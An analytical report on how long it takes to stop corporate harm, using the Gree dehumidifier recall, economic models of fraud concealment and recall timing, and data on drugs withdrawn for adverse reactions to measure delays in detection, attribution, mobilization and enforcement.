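# How long it takes to correct corporate harm: detection, attribution, mobilization and enforcement

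## The four stages and how to date them

Correction latency is the time from the first harm caused by a firm's product or conduct until the harm stops or falls sharply. During that time, people have to notice the harm, trace it to the firm, put the firm under pressure it cannot ignore, and get the conduct to end. Any of these steps can take most of the time. Speeding up one step does little if the delay is in another, as when courts get faster but nobody has connected the injury to a product, or monitoring improves but a regulator has already known of the hazard for years. The slowest step may be different for firms that hand most of their managers' and employees' decisions to AI systems, because automation may speed up or slow down some steps more than others.

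### One product, from first fire to recall

The case of a line of dehumidifiers that caught fire in American homes is simple, and its dates are unusually well documented. Gree Electric Appliances, of Zhuhai, China, made the dehumidifiers, a subsidiary in Hong Kong exported them, and Gree USA, a joint venture in California, imported them. The three companies later agreed to a chronology to resolve a criminal case. This chronology, Gree's *Statement of Facts* (2021), is based largely on dated emails and one recorded meeting.

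Detection is the stage that runs from the first harm until someone able to report it notices it. In the Gree case, it ended on 26 July 2012, when the chief executive of Gree USA watched a video of a burning unit and forwarded it to Hong Kong marked urgent. The video was the third report of a fire since about June. The companies eventually listed nineteen fires for the regulator, and all but one occurred between 14 June 2012 and 15 April 2013.

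Attribution comes next, and lasts until the deciding body has the proof it requires of the cause and of the responsible firm. Gree itself found the cause in less than two months. Gree USA tested units from its own warehouse and told colleagues in Hong Kong on 4 September that they burned. On 19 September a manager from Hong Kong described two defects: the compressor could overheat and cause electrical arcing, and the plastic that the arcing could ignite did not meet the fire-resistance standard of UL, a product-testing organization. But the deciding body was the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), and nobody told it. The manager wanted to delay any recall by six to nine months, arguing that an immediate one would hurt sales and that cool weather would prevent fires. New reports of fires in October contradicted the argument about the weather. Gree USA's chief executive wrote four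 times in September that he would or might report the defects, but did not. By January a lawyer and an insurance company had recommended reporting them.

The companies first reported to CPSC on 14 March 2013 but did not mention the defects. In a fuller report on 30 April, they still maintained that they had not concluded the units were a substantial hazard. By mid-July, Gree had decided on a recall and had told the agency. Mid-July is the best available stand-in for the date of accepted proof, because the agreed chronology does not give the date when CPSC's staff reached their own conclusion.

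Mobilization runs from accepted proof until a court, regulator, legislature or market imposes a demand the firm cannot ignore. In the Gree case, it took about two months. On 12 September 2013, Gree and CPSC announced the recall of 2.2 million dehumidifiers. CPSC's notice, *Gree Recalls 12 Brands of Dehumidifiers* (2013), offered owners a refund. The recall was nominally voluntary, but US law forbids anyone to sell a product under this kind of recall, so it still bound importers and shops.

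The last stage, enforcement, runs from the demand until the harmful conduct actually stops or someone repairs the damage at its source. In this case, its end is the hardest of the four to date. Reported fires rose from 46 at the original recall to 121 by May 2014, according to CPSC's *Gree Reannounces Dehumidifier Recall Due to Serious Fire and Burn Hazards* (2014), and had reached 450 by the time of CPSC's *Gree Reannounces Dehumidifier Recall Following 450 Fires* (2016). These totals are cumulative, and a recall prompts owners to report old fires, so the increases exaggerate how many fires happened after the recall. In a 2023 warning CPSC still put the total at about 450, so either the fires had nearly stopped by the end of 2016 or the agency repeated an old figure. The same warning mentioned four deaths in house fires that recalled units may have caused, one in 2016 and three in 2022.

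Five events mark off the four stages. Even in a case this well documented, most of them have more than one defensible date.

| Event | What marks it | Early reading for Gree | Late reading for Gree |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harm | The product or conduct first injures someone or damages property | 14 June 2012, start of the main run of listed fires | July 2012, the month CPSC later gave |
| First noticing | Someone able to report the harm learns of it | 26 July 2012, Gree USA's chief executive | 14 March 2013, CPSC |
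| Accepted proof | The deciding body has the proof it requires | 19 September 2012, if the firm's own engineers suffice | Mid-July 2013, when Gree conceded a recall |
| Binding demand | The firm faces a demand it cannot ignore | 12 September 2013, the recall | The same |
| Effective remedy | The harm stops or falls sharply | 12 September 2013, if a recall counts | After 2022, if that year's deaths count |

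Depending on the reading, the latency is fifteen months or more than ten years.

### Choices that move the dates

Much of the spread comes from deciding whose knowledge counts as detection. Detection is private when only the firm knows of the harm and public when outsiders do. Each householder knew about one fire, but only the firm could see that there were several. By the private date, detection took six weeks and attribution nearly a year; by the public date, detection took nine months and attribution four. The total is thirteen months either way, but the time Gree stayed silent counts as attribution in the first case and detection in the second. A long detection stage in a dataset can therefore mean either that nobody knew of the harm or that somebody knew and kept quiet, and better sensors would help only if nobody knew.

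Fires destroyed at least $2.1 million worth of property during the silence, from September 2012 to April 2013. Most of that damage probably came from machines already in people's homes, whose owners had no warning. Gree USA's monthly sales figures for the same period add up to at least 87,000 defective units, roughly 4 percent of the number recalled.

Peloton's case resembles Gree's. In December 2018, the exercise equipment maker began receiving reports of people being pulled under its Tread+ treadmill. CBS News reported more than 150 incidents, including the death of a child and 13 injuries. Peloton paid $19 million to settle charges that it had knowingly failed to report the defect immediately and had continued to distribute the treadmills after their recall (CPSC, *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty*, 2023).

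The dates depend even more on the standard of proof. A doctor who sees the same rare injury in three patients on one drug suspects the drug. An epidemiological study, which compares how often exposed and unexposed people fall ill, gives firmer evidence, and a court requires evidence that the firm's product harmed the particular plaintiff. These three points can be years apart. In its 2001 study of late responses to early warnings, the European Environment Agency described a range of "levels of proof", from reasonable grounds for concern to the criminal law's standard of beyond reasonable doubt. It treated the choice among them as something people have to agree on.

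Gree's engineers had their explanation in September 2012. The company paid a $15.45 million penalty in March 2016 without admitting the charges (CPSC, *Gree Agrees to Pay Record $15.45 Million Civil Penalty*, 2016), and admitted the facts only in October 2021. Two executives of Gree USA were convicted at trial in November 2023 and sentenced to prison in June 2025, according to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*. If that verdict were the accepted proof, attribution would come ten years after the recall, and mobilization would have a negative length. The verdict also established what the executives knew and withheld, not what set the plastic alight. The sensible rule is to use the standard of proof of whichever body makes the demand. A hospital may stop using a drug on a doctor's suspicion, for example, while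 a regulator waits for the study. This rule makes attribution look slow wherever the deciding body sets a high bar, even if researchers suspected the cause early on.

*Twelve late lessons*, the European Environment Agency's collection of hazard histories by many writers, faced a similar problem. It asked each writer to date the first credible scientific early warning and, separately, the main actions or failures to act by regulators and other responsible bodies. Dating by events still leaves plenty to argue about, but the arguments are about a particular day or year.

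Dating the remedy also depends on what counts as one. The 2016 penalty punished Gree for its silence but did not remove any dehumidifiers from homes, and a ban on sales does nothing about units already sold. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness* defines an effective recall by its results, beginning with whether it mitigates the hazard. Those results are often modest. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) found that firms had corrected 65 percent of recalled units across 865 closed cases from fiscal years 2014 to 2016. That figure overstates how well recalls reach products in people's homes, because it includes stock still with manufacturers and shops, which is far easier to retrieve. According to WHIO-TV, the nonprofit Kids in Danger found that only 22 percent of children's products recalled in 2022 had been returned, repaired or destroyed. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress,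 has warned that the correction rate alone may not accurately show whether a recall worked. A product with a low correction rate can cause little further harm if most owners threw it away long ago, and one with a high rate can still cause harm if the units left in use are the dangerous ones.

Effective remedy here means that the harm itself stops or falls sharply, whatever fines, promises or laws came before. This definition matters more than those for noticing, proof or demand because the total time runs from the first harm to the effective remedy. Moving any of the dates in between only shifts time between adjacent stages.

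### Where the idea of stages comes from

Sociologists of law were the first to describe the early stages. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) sets out three steps by which an injury becomes a dispute. In naming, people recognize that an experience has injured them. In blaming, they hold someone else at fault and believe that something could be done about it. In claiming, they take the grievance to that party and ask for a remedy. A dispute begins if the party refuses, or stalls in a way that feels like refusal. The running example is a shipyard worker with asbestosis who for years assumed that shortness of breath was a normal result of installing insulation.

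Felstiner and colleagues called these stages "subjective, unstable, reactive, complicated, and incomplete", which makes them hard to date. A stage can begin or end in someone's mind with no outward sign. People revise whom they blame as they talk to lawyers, friends and opponents. Asking workers about their symptoms may itself make them notice an illness, and asking years later is little better, because people's memories shift to fit the outcome. Felstiner and colleagues wanted researchers to follow disputes as they happened. Gree's emails are useful because the people involved wrote down what they knew on the day they knew it.

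Only a small fraction of harmful experiences ever become disputes. Most drop out early, when people do not see the injury as an injury or complain only to those close to them. A sample of lawsuits or recalls therefore includes only the harms that got that far, and it omits harms that nobody ever recognized, for which latency has no end date.

Naming and blaming correspond roughly to detection and attribution, but only from the victim's side. A victim can blame someone without convincing anyone else, so blaming has no event comparable to the acceptance of proof. The scheme also ends at the dispute, with no stage for stopping the harm. Felstiner and colleagues noticed this gap, observing that some victims of a defective product want the manufacturer to change how it makes the product, but courts that award only money turn this wish for safety into a payment to individuals.

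The other half came from economic policy. Milton Friedman's *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948) proposed that government budgets should respond automatically to booms and slumps. To compare this with case-by-case decisions, it divided the total delay into three lags: between the need for action and its recognition, between recognition and action, and between action and effect. The first lag could be negative if forecasters saw a slump coming, though Friedman thought little of their record. He also suspected a trade-off between the second and third lags. A central bank can buy or sell securities very promptly, but the effects probably take longest to be felt, while public spending is slow to change but then affects employment almost at once. Friedman admitted that much of this was conjecture and that there was no trustworthy evidence on the third lag.

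His third lag is the time after the decision in which the problem continues, which the sociologists left out. He didn't need an attribution stage, because a government can respond to a slump without proving who caused it, and no defendant is withholding the evidence. Victims also don't have to push a reluctant authority into acting, which is much of what mobilization involves.

A more recent paper, *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), separates three delays in governing robots that run on general AI models. Observational lag is the time until the robots' deployment and its effects on work become reliably visible. Institutional lag runs from a verified signal to a substantive response, and distributive lag is the time until support reaches the affected workers or regions. A changed legal obligation, a formal review, the start of a funded programme or the arrival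 of material help ends the institutional lag, but a public statement or preliminary consultation does not. Liu also recommends reading each interval together with its coverage, since an agency may respond quickly to the few deployments it can see and miss the rest. The order of the lags is not fixed, and neither is the order of the four stages, which can also overlap or drop out.

Liu would start timing at deployment, before anyone has been harmed, and stop when help arrives, which may happen while the harm continues. A formal review would end the institutional lag, although a firm under review can usually carry on as before. Liu gives attribution no interval of its own but treats it as a serious accountability problem, because the company that controls a model may be far from the warehouse where the model's effects appear. The paper proposes how to measure lags but doesn't measure any.

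The four-stage split is an analytical tool drawn from work of this kind. Its detection stage comes from naming and the recognition lag, and its enforcement stage from Friedman's effect lag. It adds a separate stage for proof because firms can contest the blame, a problem that doesn't arise with business cycles. No standard dataset codes all four stages. Private detection is the date most often missing because the evidence for it rarely becomes public. The Gree emails of September 2012 are public because prosecutors brought the first corporate criminal case under the Consumer Product Safety Act.

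## How stage delays add up, in theory

Once the five events in a case have dates, the correction latency *T* is the sum of detection *D*, attribution *A*, mobilization *M* and enforcement *E*:

$$T = D + A + M + E$$

Mobilization took only about two of the fifteen months between the first fire and Gree's recall. If Gree and CPSC had arranged the recall ten times faster, owners would have heard about it less than two months sooner.

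### The limit on speeding up one stage

Suppose a stage takes up a share *s* of the total and becomes *k* times faster, while the other stages stay as long as they were. The new total, as a fraction of the old one, is

$$1 - s + \frac{s}{k}$$

If a harm goes unnoticed for 8 years, then takes 4 years of attribution, 5 of mobilization and 3 of enforcement, correcting it takes 20 years. Detection accounts for 40% of that time. Making detection ten times faster would cut the total to 12.8 years, or 64% of what it was. Even instant detection would leave 12 years. A second tenfold improvement would therefore save less than nine months, whereas halving mobilization would save two and a half years.

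Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, was arguing against connecting many processors as the way to make computers faster. About 40 percent of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, such as managing data, which apparently had to run in sequence. Amdahl (1967) concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much. The paper does not include the formula, which came later.

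*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the formula to AI in chip design. If writing the code that describes a circuit takes 20 percent of a project and AI writes it 20 times faster, the whole project goes only 1.235 times faster. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project would go only 1.25 times faster. The paper uses this to argue against one faulty extrapolation, and leaves open whether AI brings broad gains. The limit applies to a change in one stage. A technology that made all four stages in the 20-year example twice as fast would cut the total to 10 years, a larger reduction than instant detection would bring.

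### Time and harm

A year of delay can injure ten people or ten thousand. If harm starts at a rate of *h* per year and grows continuously at rate *g*, adding it up over the whole latency gives

$$H = \frac{h}{g}(e^{gT} - 1)$$

Suppose each of the four stages lasts one year and harm doubles every year, perhaps because sales do. (The growth rate *g* is then about 0.69.) If the first year's harm is 1, the next three years bring 2, 4 and 8, for a total of 15. Only 1/15 of the harm occurs during detection, while 8/15 occurs during enforcement, though both stages last equally long.

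Removing the year of detection would prevent as much harm as removing the year of enforcement, even though eight times as much harm occurs during enforcement. Without the detection year, every later stage happens a year earlier. In both cases, the process ends after three years and total harm is 7. As long as the stages follow one another and growth is steady, a year saved at any stage removes the last and worst year. The share of harm in each stage shows when people were hurt, but it is a poor guide to which delay is most worth reducing.

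The limit on what speeding up one stage can achieve also matters less when harm is growing. If harm doubles every four years in the 20-year example, tenfold faster detection still cuts the time by only 36 percent, but it cuts total harm by 74 percent.

Steady growth is a strong assumption. Sales level off, and a recall usually stops new sales, so harm would rarely keep doubling throughout enforcement. If the rate of harm is constant, total harm is *h* times *T*, and each stage's share of the harm equals its share of the time. If the rate halves every year, the shares in the four-year example reverse, and detection accounts for 8/15 of the total.

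When diseases appear long after exposure, most of the harm also occurs at the beginning, but for a different reason. Mesothelioma, a cancer strongly associated with asbestos, typically appears at least 30 years after the first exposure, according to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. Most current mesothelioma deaths in Britain result from the heavy industrial use of asbestos between 1950 and 1980. Symptoms are usually non-specific and appear late, and patients often die within twelve months of their onset, according to *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026).

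For such diseases, it helps to count harm when exposure happens rather than when illness appears. Suppose a factory exposes the same number of workers each year to a substance that makes some of them ill exactly 30 years later. If it takes another ten years after the first cases to prove the cause and stop the exposure, the exposure lasts 40 years, and three quarters of the harm comes from exposure before anyone fell ill. Instant attribution, mobilization and enforcement could prevent at most the remaining quarter. New cases would also keep appearing for 30 years after the last exposure, so dating the remedy by the fall in deaths adds decades to the enforcement stage that no regulator could shorten. To prevent most of the harm, someone has to find the danger before people fall ill, for example through tests on animals, and others have to act on the finding.

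### Stages that overlap, loop back or drop out

If the five dates fall in order, the four delays between them add up to the total by definition. The speed-up formula holds only if changing the length of one stage doesn't change the lengths of the others, and often it does.

Stages often overlap. Campaigners may be pressing for a new law while scientists are still working on the proof. If the proof is ready first, enforcement still has to wait for the law. *Between Spark and Silicon* describes the same problem in chip design, where faster writing saves no time if the slower writing was already finishing before a scheduled review.

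A later stage can also help complete an earlier one. A lawsuit is part of mobilization, but in the United States it can force a company to hand over internal documents, which may supply proof that nobody outside the company had. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) examines how the chemical company DuPont came to emit the toxic chemical PFOA for six decades. In an earlier version of the paper, the evidence on DuPont's decisions came from internal documents disclosed in trials. Where proof depends on lawsuits, faster courts shorten attribution as well as mobilization, and the formula understates the gain. A quick settlement may prolong attribution if it keeps the documents from becoming public.

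A regulator can also act before harm to people is proven. Harris, in *Environmental Policy Making*, describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dealt with diesel cars. Scientists had known since the 1950s that residues from diesel exhaust caused cancer in laboratory animals. In the late 1970s, American carmakers announced that they would convert a quarter of their passenger cars to diesel, which would have raised the public's exposure to diesel exhaust particles an estimated 1,000-fold. By 1979, EPA scientists had found that extracts of the particles caused mutations in bacteria, but there was almost no solid evidence on people. A study of London transport workers had found no extra cancer but was too small to rule it out, and results from new studies were about five years away.

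EPA proposed a limit of 0.6 grams of particles per mile anyway. If we apply the deciding body's own standard of proof, the attribution stage was short because the agency had set a low standard. The main exposure hadn't begun, so there was almost no latency to measure.

Speed mattered because the stages depended on each other. Diesel production required $3 billion to $4 billion of investment over about a decade. The longer EPA waited for proof, the more of this money the carmakers would have spent, and the harder it would have become to impose strict limits. Harris, an economist and physician, argues that the carmakers therefore had a reason to invest as fast as possible. In this report's terms, an extra year of attribution could also lengthen mobilization.

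Acting early also has risks. On diesel cars, the National Research Council warned EPA that an irrevocable decision based on what was then known could be an expensive mistake. The expected demand for those cars never came. An agency that bans something harmless may also find it harder to keep its next ban in place. Harris recommends small early steps that are cheap to reverse and that produce information about the hazard and the cost of controlling it.

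### Three ways to find the dominant stage

The dominant stage is the one that accounts for most of the latency. Three measures of this are the stage's duration, the harm done during it, and how much sooner the remedy would have come without it. The same case can have a different dominant stage under each measure.

Suppose the stages again take 8, 4, 5 and 3 years and harm doubles every four years, but the regulator can't act without a new statute. Campaigners have wanted the statute from the start for unrelated reasons, and the legislature passes it in year 17. The regulator, which has had its proof since year 12, issues its demand as soon as the statute passes, and the harm stops in year 20.

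| Stage | Length | Share of time | Share of harm | Remedy would come sooner by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 8 years | 40% | 10% | 0 years |
| Attribution | 4 years | 20% | 13% | 0 years |
| Mobilization | 5 years | 25% | 36% | 5 years |
| Enforcement | 3 years | 15% | 42% | 3 years |

Detection took longest, but the largest share of the harm occurred during enforcement, the shortest stage. Instant detection would not have brought the remedy any sooner, because the proof would have been ready in year 4 but gone unused until the statute passed in year 17. If the statute had already been in place when the proof was actually ready, the remedy would have come five years earlier, so by this measure mobilization caused the most delay.

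The savings in the last column can't be added together, either. Removing the detection delay alone saves nothing and removing the mobilization delay alone saves five years, but removing both saves thirteen, because earlier proof becomes useful once there is a law under which to act on it. A reform may therefore seem to fail only because another reform it depends on hasn't happened yet.

The last measure is the one that matters for policy, and it is also the hardest to get. Measuring time requires only dates, and measuring harm requires a count of injuries by year. How much sooner the remedy would have come is counterfactual, so estimating it requires either a good argument about what everyone was waiting for or a case where somebody did speed up one stage.

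### Delay as the firm's choice

Gree's managers knew the cause of the fires and argued over how long to wait, so at least part of the delay was a decision. The analysis so far has treated the length of each stage as given, but a firm that makes such decisions will also respond to changes in other stages.

The total delay affects whether a firm causes the harm in the first place. The earlier version of *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* argues that lawsuits failed to deter DuPont because of the long lag between emitting the chemical and having to pay for it. To a firm that discounts at 10 percent a year, a $1 billion fine due in 20 years is equivalent to about $149 million paid now. If faster detection brings the fine forward to 12.8 years, as in the example above, that figure roughly doubles to $295 million without any change in the law.

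*Is Pollution Value Maximizing?* (2017), an early summary of the same research, calculates that even managers who had foreseen every later legal liability would have preferred to pollute, as long as they thought the chance of getting caught was below 19 percent. By that calculation, the pollution was a reasonable bet for shareholders, and explaining it doesn't require assuming that DuPont's managers were short-sighted or acting against the owners' interests.

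#### Suppressing the signal

*Information Production, Misconduct Effort, and the Duration of Corporate Fraud* (Black, Nilsson and colleagues, 2016) models how long a firm can keep an accounting fraud going. In the model, auditors, analysts and others examine each set of accounts a firm publishes. A manipulating firm's accounts produce a bad signal with probability *p*, and an honest firm's accounts never do.

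Monitors, meaning regulators, large investors and board members, see these signals and decide whether to intervene. Intervention is costly and is worthwhile only if the firm is a manipulator. If manipulators are rare enough, it isn't worth investigating a firm at random. Each clean set of accounts makes a firm look a little more honest, so monitors who had no reason to intervene at the start have even less reason later, and they wait for a bad signal.

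The hazard rate, the chance that a fraud still running ends in the next period, is therefore *p*, and the expected length of the fraud is 1/*p* periods. If quarterly accounts give a bad signal one time in ten, the average fraud lasts ten quarters. Adding a second watcher who is equally skilled and detects signals independently raises the chance to 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.19, and shortens the average to 5.3 quarters. The gain is smaller if the two watchers tend to notice and miss the same things, and there is no gain if they always do.

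The firm can also push *p* down. It gains *B* in each period in which the fraud survives, loses *L* if caught, and pays a cost *c* for an amount of concealment effort *e*. It chooses *e* to maximize

$$(1 - p(e))B - p(e)L - c(e)$$

A firm does best to put effort into concealment until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. The benefit is a lower chance of losing the gain *B* and paying the penalty *L*, so the firms with the most to gain from fraud also work hardest to hide it. For the same reason, a heavier penalty makes firms that still cheat hide more, although it deters others from starting. If concealment halves the chance of a signal from each of the two watchers to 0.05, the average fraud again lasts slightly more than ten quarters, and adding the second watcher has made almost no difference.

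Better monitoring also changes which frauds remain. Firms with little to gain never start, or they stop on their own if detection becomes more likely as the fraud goes on. The firms that continue until someone catches them are those that gain the most, and if their gains rise with others' losses, they also do the most damage.

Black and colleagues later tested the model on American accounting cases, but the theory covers only detection. It assumes that one bad signal proves guilt and that monitors step in at once and end the fraud, so the other three stages take no time. If false alarms are possible, attribution takes time too. Suppose 5 percent of firms manipulate, and these firms give off a bad signal 10 percent of the time, while honest firms give one off 5 percent of the time. A bad signal then raises the chance that a firm is cheating from 5 percent to just under 10 percent, and a sensible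 monitor would want more evidence before doing anything expensive.

#### Waiting with the recall

In Black and colleagues' model, managers keep outsiders from noticing. *Before It's Too Late* (Mao, Dong and Lee, 2022) models a profit-maximizing manufacturer that has itself noticed a possible defect. The firm first investigates, and it can spend money to finish sooner. If the defect proves minor, the firm pays some compensation. If it is serious enough for a recall, the firm chooses the recall date.

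Sales follow a Bass diffusion curve, a standard marketing model in which the first buyers respond to outside influences such as the media and later buyers follow those who have already bought. Sales therefore climb, peak and fade. A recall brings bad publicity, which can end sales early, so a company that waits can sell more units at a profit. But every unit sold before the recall adds to repair and compensation costs, and a government penalty grows with the time between identifying the defect and recalling the product.

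The trade-off is easiest to see in a simpler case than theirs, where a recall ends all sales. A firm sells 10,000 units a month at a margin of $100, and each unit sold costs $60 to recall. By staying silent for one more month, the firm earns $1 million and adds $600,000 to the recall bill. Waiting is profitable unless it raises the expected penalty by more than $400,000. If a recall cost $120 per unit, the firm would lose money by waiting even with no penalty.

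In the full model, a firm considers delay when it noticed the defect early, media coverage of a recall would hurt its sales badly, and its margin is high relative to the cost of the recall. Early detection makes delay more attractive because most of the product's sales are still to come. *Before It's Too Late* (2021), an earlier abstract, therefore reports that noticing a defect sooner doesn't necessarily lead to an earlier recall or to more effort in investigating it. This is worse than the limit in Amdahl's law, under which faster detection at least shortens the total by the time saved in detection. In this model, the firm may use up all of that time by staying silent.

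Firms that plan to delay a recall also investigate less, and their effort falls further when the defect is more likely to require one. The fine depends on the time between identifying the defect and recalling the product, so it rewards a firm for not identifying the defect. A firm that intends to wait anyway gains nothing by learning early that the problem is serious, so its only reason to investigate quickly is the chance that the problem is minor. If it were certain that the defect required a recall, its best choice would be not to investigate.

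A firm may also overstate how long its investigation took to make the gap look shorter. Mao and colleagues consider two ways to counter this. The regulator can base the penalty on the overstated time as well as the delay, but then it has to work out how long an honest investigation would have taken. Or it can impose a lump-sum penalty for any proven manipulation, such as hiding reports of defects. The lump sum requires only evidence that the firm cheated.

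As in the model, Gree wanted to delay because it worried about sales, but it did so by withholding what it had found, not by prolonging the investigation. There is also broader evidence that firms choose when to recall. *The Social Cost of Strategic Disclosure Timing* (Xie, 2021) found that the delay before vehicle recalls depends strongly on whether the manufacturer has debt coming due, which is unrelated to how hard a defect is to find. The US vehicle safety regulator did not time its investigations according to the firms' debts.

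Regulators' attempts to inform the public sooner can also affect these choices. The US vehicle regulator announces its investigations while they are under way, whereas the British regulator tells consumers only if it concludes that there is a defect. *Cover-Up of Vehicle Defects* (Cho, DeMiguel and Hwang, 2020) compares the two policies in a model where a carmaker gets a private and possibly mistaken sign of a defect and decides whether to report it. Under either policy, the carmaker has a reason to hide a defect that probably exists but would do only moderate harm. Under the American policy, it also has a reason to hide a possible defect that could do serious harm but has only a moderate chance of being real, because reporting it would set off a public investigation and reduce sales immediately, even if there turned out to be no defect. The paper suggests keeping investigations confidential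 when the potential harm is serious, so that carmakers are more willing to report these suspected defects to the regulator, although consumers would hear about them later.

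## Withdrawn medicines: waiting for the first report and waiting for action

In Mao and colleagues' recall model, a manufacturer that notices a defect sooner may wait longer before acting. Medicines can show whether faster detection brings faster remedies in practice, because doctors publish reports of suspected side effects and regulators announce when drugs leave the market. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) collected the dates of both for drugs withdrawn between 1953 and 2013.

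The study covered prescription drugs that a regulator or manufacturer had withdrawn in at least one country because of a suspected adverse reaction. It excluded herbal and over-the-counter products and purely commercial withdrawals. It used three dates for each drug. The launch year came from World Health Organization (WHO) lists and reference books or, for 16 drugs, from the first recorded use in people. The first report was the earliest publication found mentioning the reaction that led to the withdrawal. The withdrawal date was the year the drug was first withdrawn in any country. The dates are whole years, so a report in December and a withdrawal the next month count as a year apart.

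For the withdrawn medicines, the median time was 8 years from launch to first report and 6 years from first report to first withdrawal. The median from launch to withdrawal was 18 years, longer than the sum of those two medians. For drugs launched after 1960, the medians were 4 years from launch to first report, 3 years from first report to first withdrawal, and 10 years from launch to withdrawal.

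These figures are consistent because the medians of the two waits, unlike their averages, don't have to add up to the figure for the total. Suppose three drugs had their first reports after 2, 8 and 20 years and left the market 16, 1 and 6 years after that. The median wait for a report is 8 years and the median wait after it is 6, but the totals are 18, 9 and 26 years, with a median of 18. One long wait is enough to make a drug's total long, and it can come before the report for some drugs and after it for others. We therefore can't divide 8 by 18 and conclude that waiting for a report took up 44 percent of the time.

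### Whether action became faster

Onakpoya and colleagues found that first reports appeared sooner for more recently launched drugs. But among drugs launched after 1960, the time between report and withdrawal did not consistently shorten. Drugs with early reports were also withdrawn no faster after those reports. They concluded that the total time had fallen largely because reports came sooner. If so, decades of better monitoring shortened the wait for the first report but did little to shorten the later stages.

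One figure in their own discussion suggests otherwise: from 1985 onwards, more than 80 percent of withdrawals came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half in the whole collection. *Drug safety* (Rawson, 2016), a commentary in the same journal, grouped the same drugs by launch period and found that all the intervals had fallen dramatically. Its table gives the medians in years, with the range for the middle half of the drugs in parentheses.

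| Launched | Drugs | Launch to first report | First report to withdrawal | Launch to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1961 | 187 | 20 (9–32) | 16 (6–28) | 37 (27–57) |
| 1961–1975 | 131 | 8 (3–15) | 5 (1–11) | 17 (10–22) |
| 1976–1990 | 75 | 3 (2–5) | 2 (0–6) | 6 (4–12) |
| 1991–2013 | 69 | 1 (0–4) | 1 (0–2) | 3 (1–6) |

The top and bottom rows both exaggerate the improvement. Onakpoya and colleagues searched for withdrawals from 1950 onwards, so a drug launched in 1900 and withdrawn in 1910 would be missing, while one launched the same year and withdrawn in 1960 would appear with a sixty-year wait. The collection includes 23 drugs launched before 1900, each of which was counted only because it stayed on the market for at least half a century. Rawson would exclude the old drugs for a different reason, which is that they were launched before modern testing and monitoring existed.

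The bottom row is subject to right truncation, a bias in which recent cases enter a dataset only if they were resolved quickly. A drug launched in 2008 appears only if some country withdrew it within about five years. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* (Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues, 2014) describes the same problem for patients. A database of reactions leaves out people who have taken a drug but will react only after the analysis date, so reactions seem to come on faster than they do.

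Truncation alone can make the time to withdrawal appear to fall sharply. Suppose that every year companies launch twenty drugs that will be withdrawn, one in each of the following twenty years. The true median time to withdrawal is always 10.5 years. A list that ends in 2013 includes all twenty drugs launched in 1990 but only five of those launched in 2008, which were withdrawn after one to five years, with a median of 3 years.

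The middle two rows are safer to compare because every drug launched by 1990 had at least 23 years to be withdrawn and counted. If we had followed the 1961–1975 drugs for only 23 years, we would still have seen at least three quarters of their withdrawals, with a median of at least 10 years. The median for the 1976–1990 drugs is 6 years, so truncation can't explain the whole fall. It also can't easily explain why the wait after the first report fell from 5 years to 2. Most of the 1976–1990 drugs had their first report within five years of launch, which left about 18 years or more for a withdrawal.

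Between these two rows, the median wait for a report fell by 63 percent and the median wait for action by 60 percent. Action sped up about as much as reporting did, which favors Rawson's side of the argument. The further fall from 2 years to 1 in the last row means little because the data are truncated and rounded to whole years.

This doesn't prove that individual regulators became quicker, because the withdrawal date is the earliest decision made anywhere, and many countries set up drug-monitoring agencies after the thalidomide disaster. The more agencies there are, the sooner one is likely to act, even if none works faster than before.

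The lack of a link between early reports and early action is also weak evidence. Rawson sees no reason to expect one, since doctors may take years to recognize a reaction that then gets a drug withdrawn within days. Truncation could also hide a real link. If only drugs withdrawn within a fixed period are counted, a drug first reported late is included only if it was withdrawn soon afterwards, while one reported early can be included even after a long wait.

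### Between the report and the withdrawal

The time from launch to first report roughly measures the detection stage. It starts too early, because the drug has not yet harmed anyone at launch, and it ends when the harm becomes public, which may be after the manufacturer learns of it. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), an earlier study of 95 drugs linked to deaths, notes that only two of the eight deaths from dithiazanine iodide appeared in published reports, while the other six were in a company brochure.

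The wait from report to withdrawal combines attribution, mobilization and at least part of enforcement. Onakpoya and colleagues blame it on the difficulty of judging causality, which would count as attribution, and on inconsistent regulatory action, which would mostly count as mobilization. They didn't date the point at which regulators had enough proof, so separating attribution from mobilization requires other evidence.

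The evidence available before the withdrawals suggests that regulators weren't usually waiting for firm proof. For 71 percent of the 462 drugs, the best evidence was case reports or similarly weak studies. The share was 85 percent for drugs launched in the 1950s and 35 percent for those launched since 2000, though the latter is only 9 of 26 drugs. Regulators may still not have had enough evidence when the first report came out, because one case rarely establishes much and an agency may want to see dozens.

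Drugs often stayed on the market long after a death was first reported. Of the 81 drugs in the 2015 study that were launched after 1950, 38 percent were withdrawn within a year of the first reported death, 15 percent in the second year and 47 percent later than that. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that some regulators were waiting for further studies, but often nobody does such studies. In a survey they cite, 52 of 63 suspected reactions described in five medical journals in 1997 had received no further detailed evaluation.

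Twelve drugs were withdrawn because of deaths from overdoses, and these withdrawals took longest. On average, they came 13 years after the first reported death, compared with 4 years for drugs that killed people at normal doses. Ten of the twelve were drugs, such as sedatives, that stop a person's breathing when taken in excess, so the cause of death was fairly clear. The harder question was whether to withdraw a medicine that was useful at the right dose, so most of the wait was probably mobilization. Some of the wait may have been justified, because withdrawing a drug deprives patients of a useful treatment.

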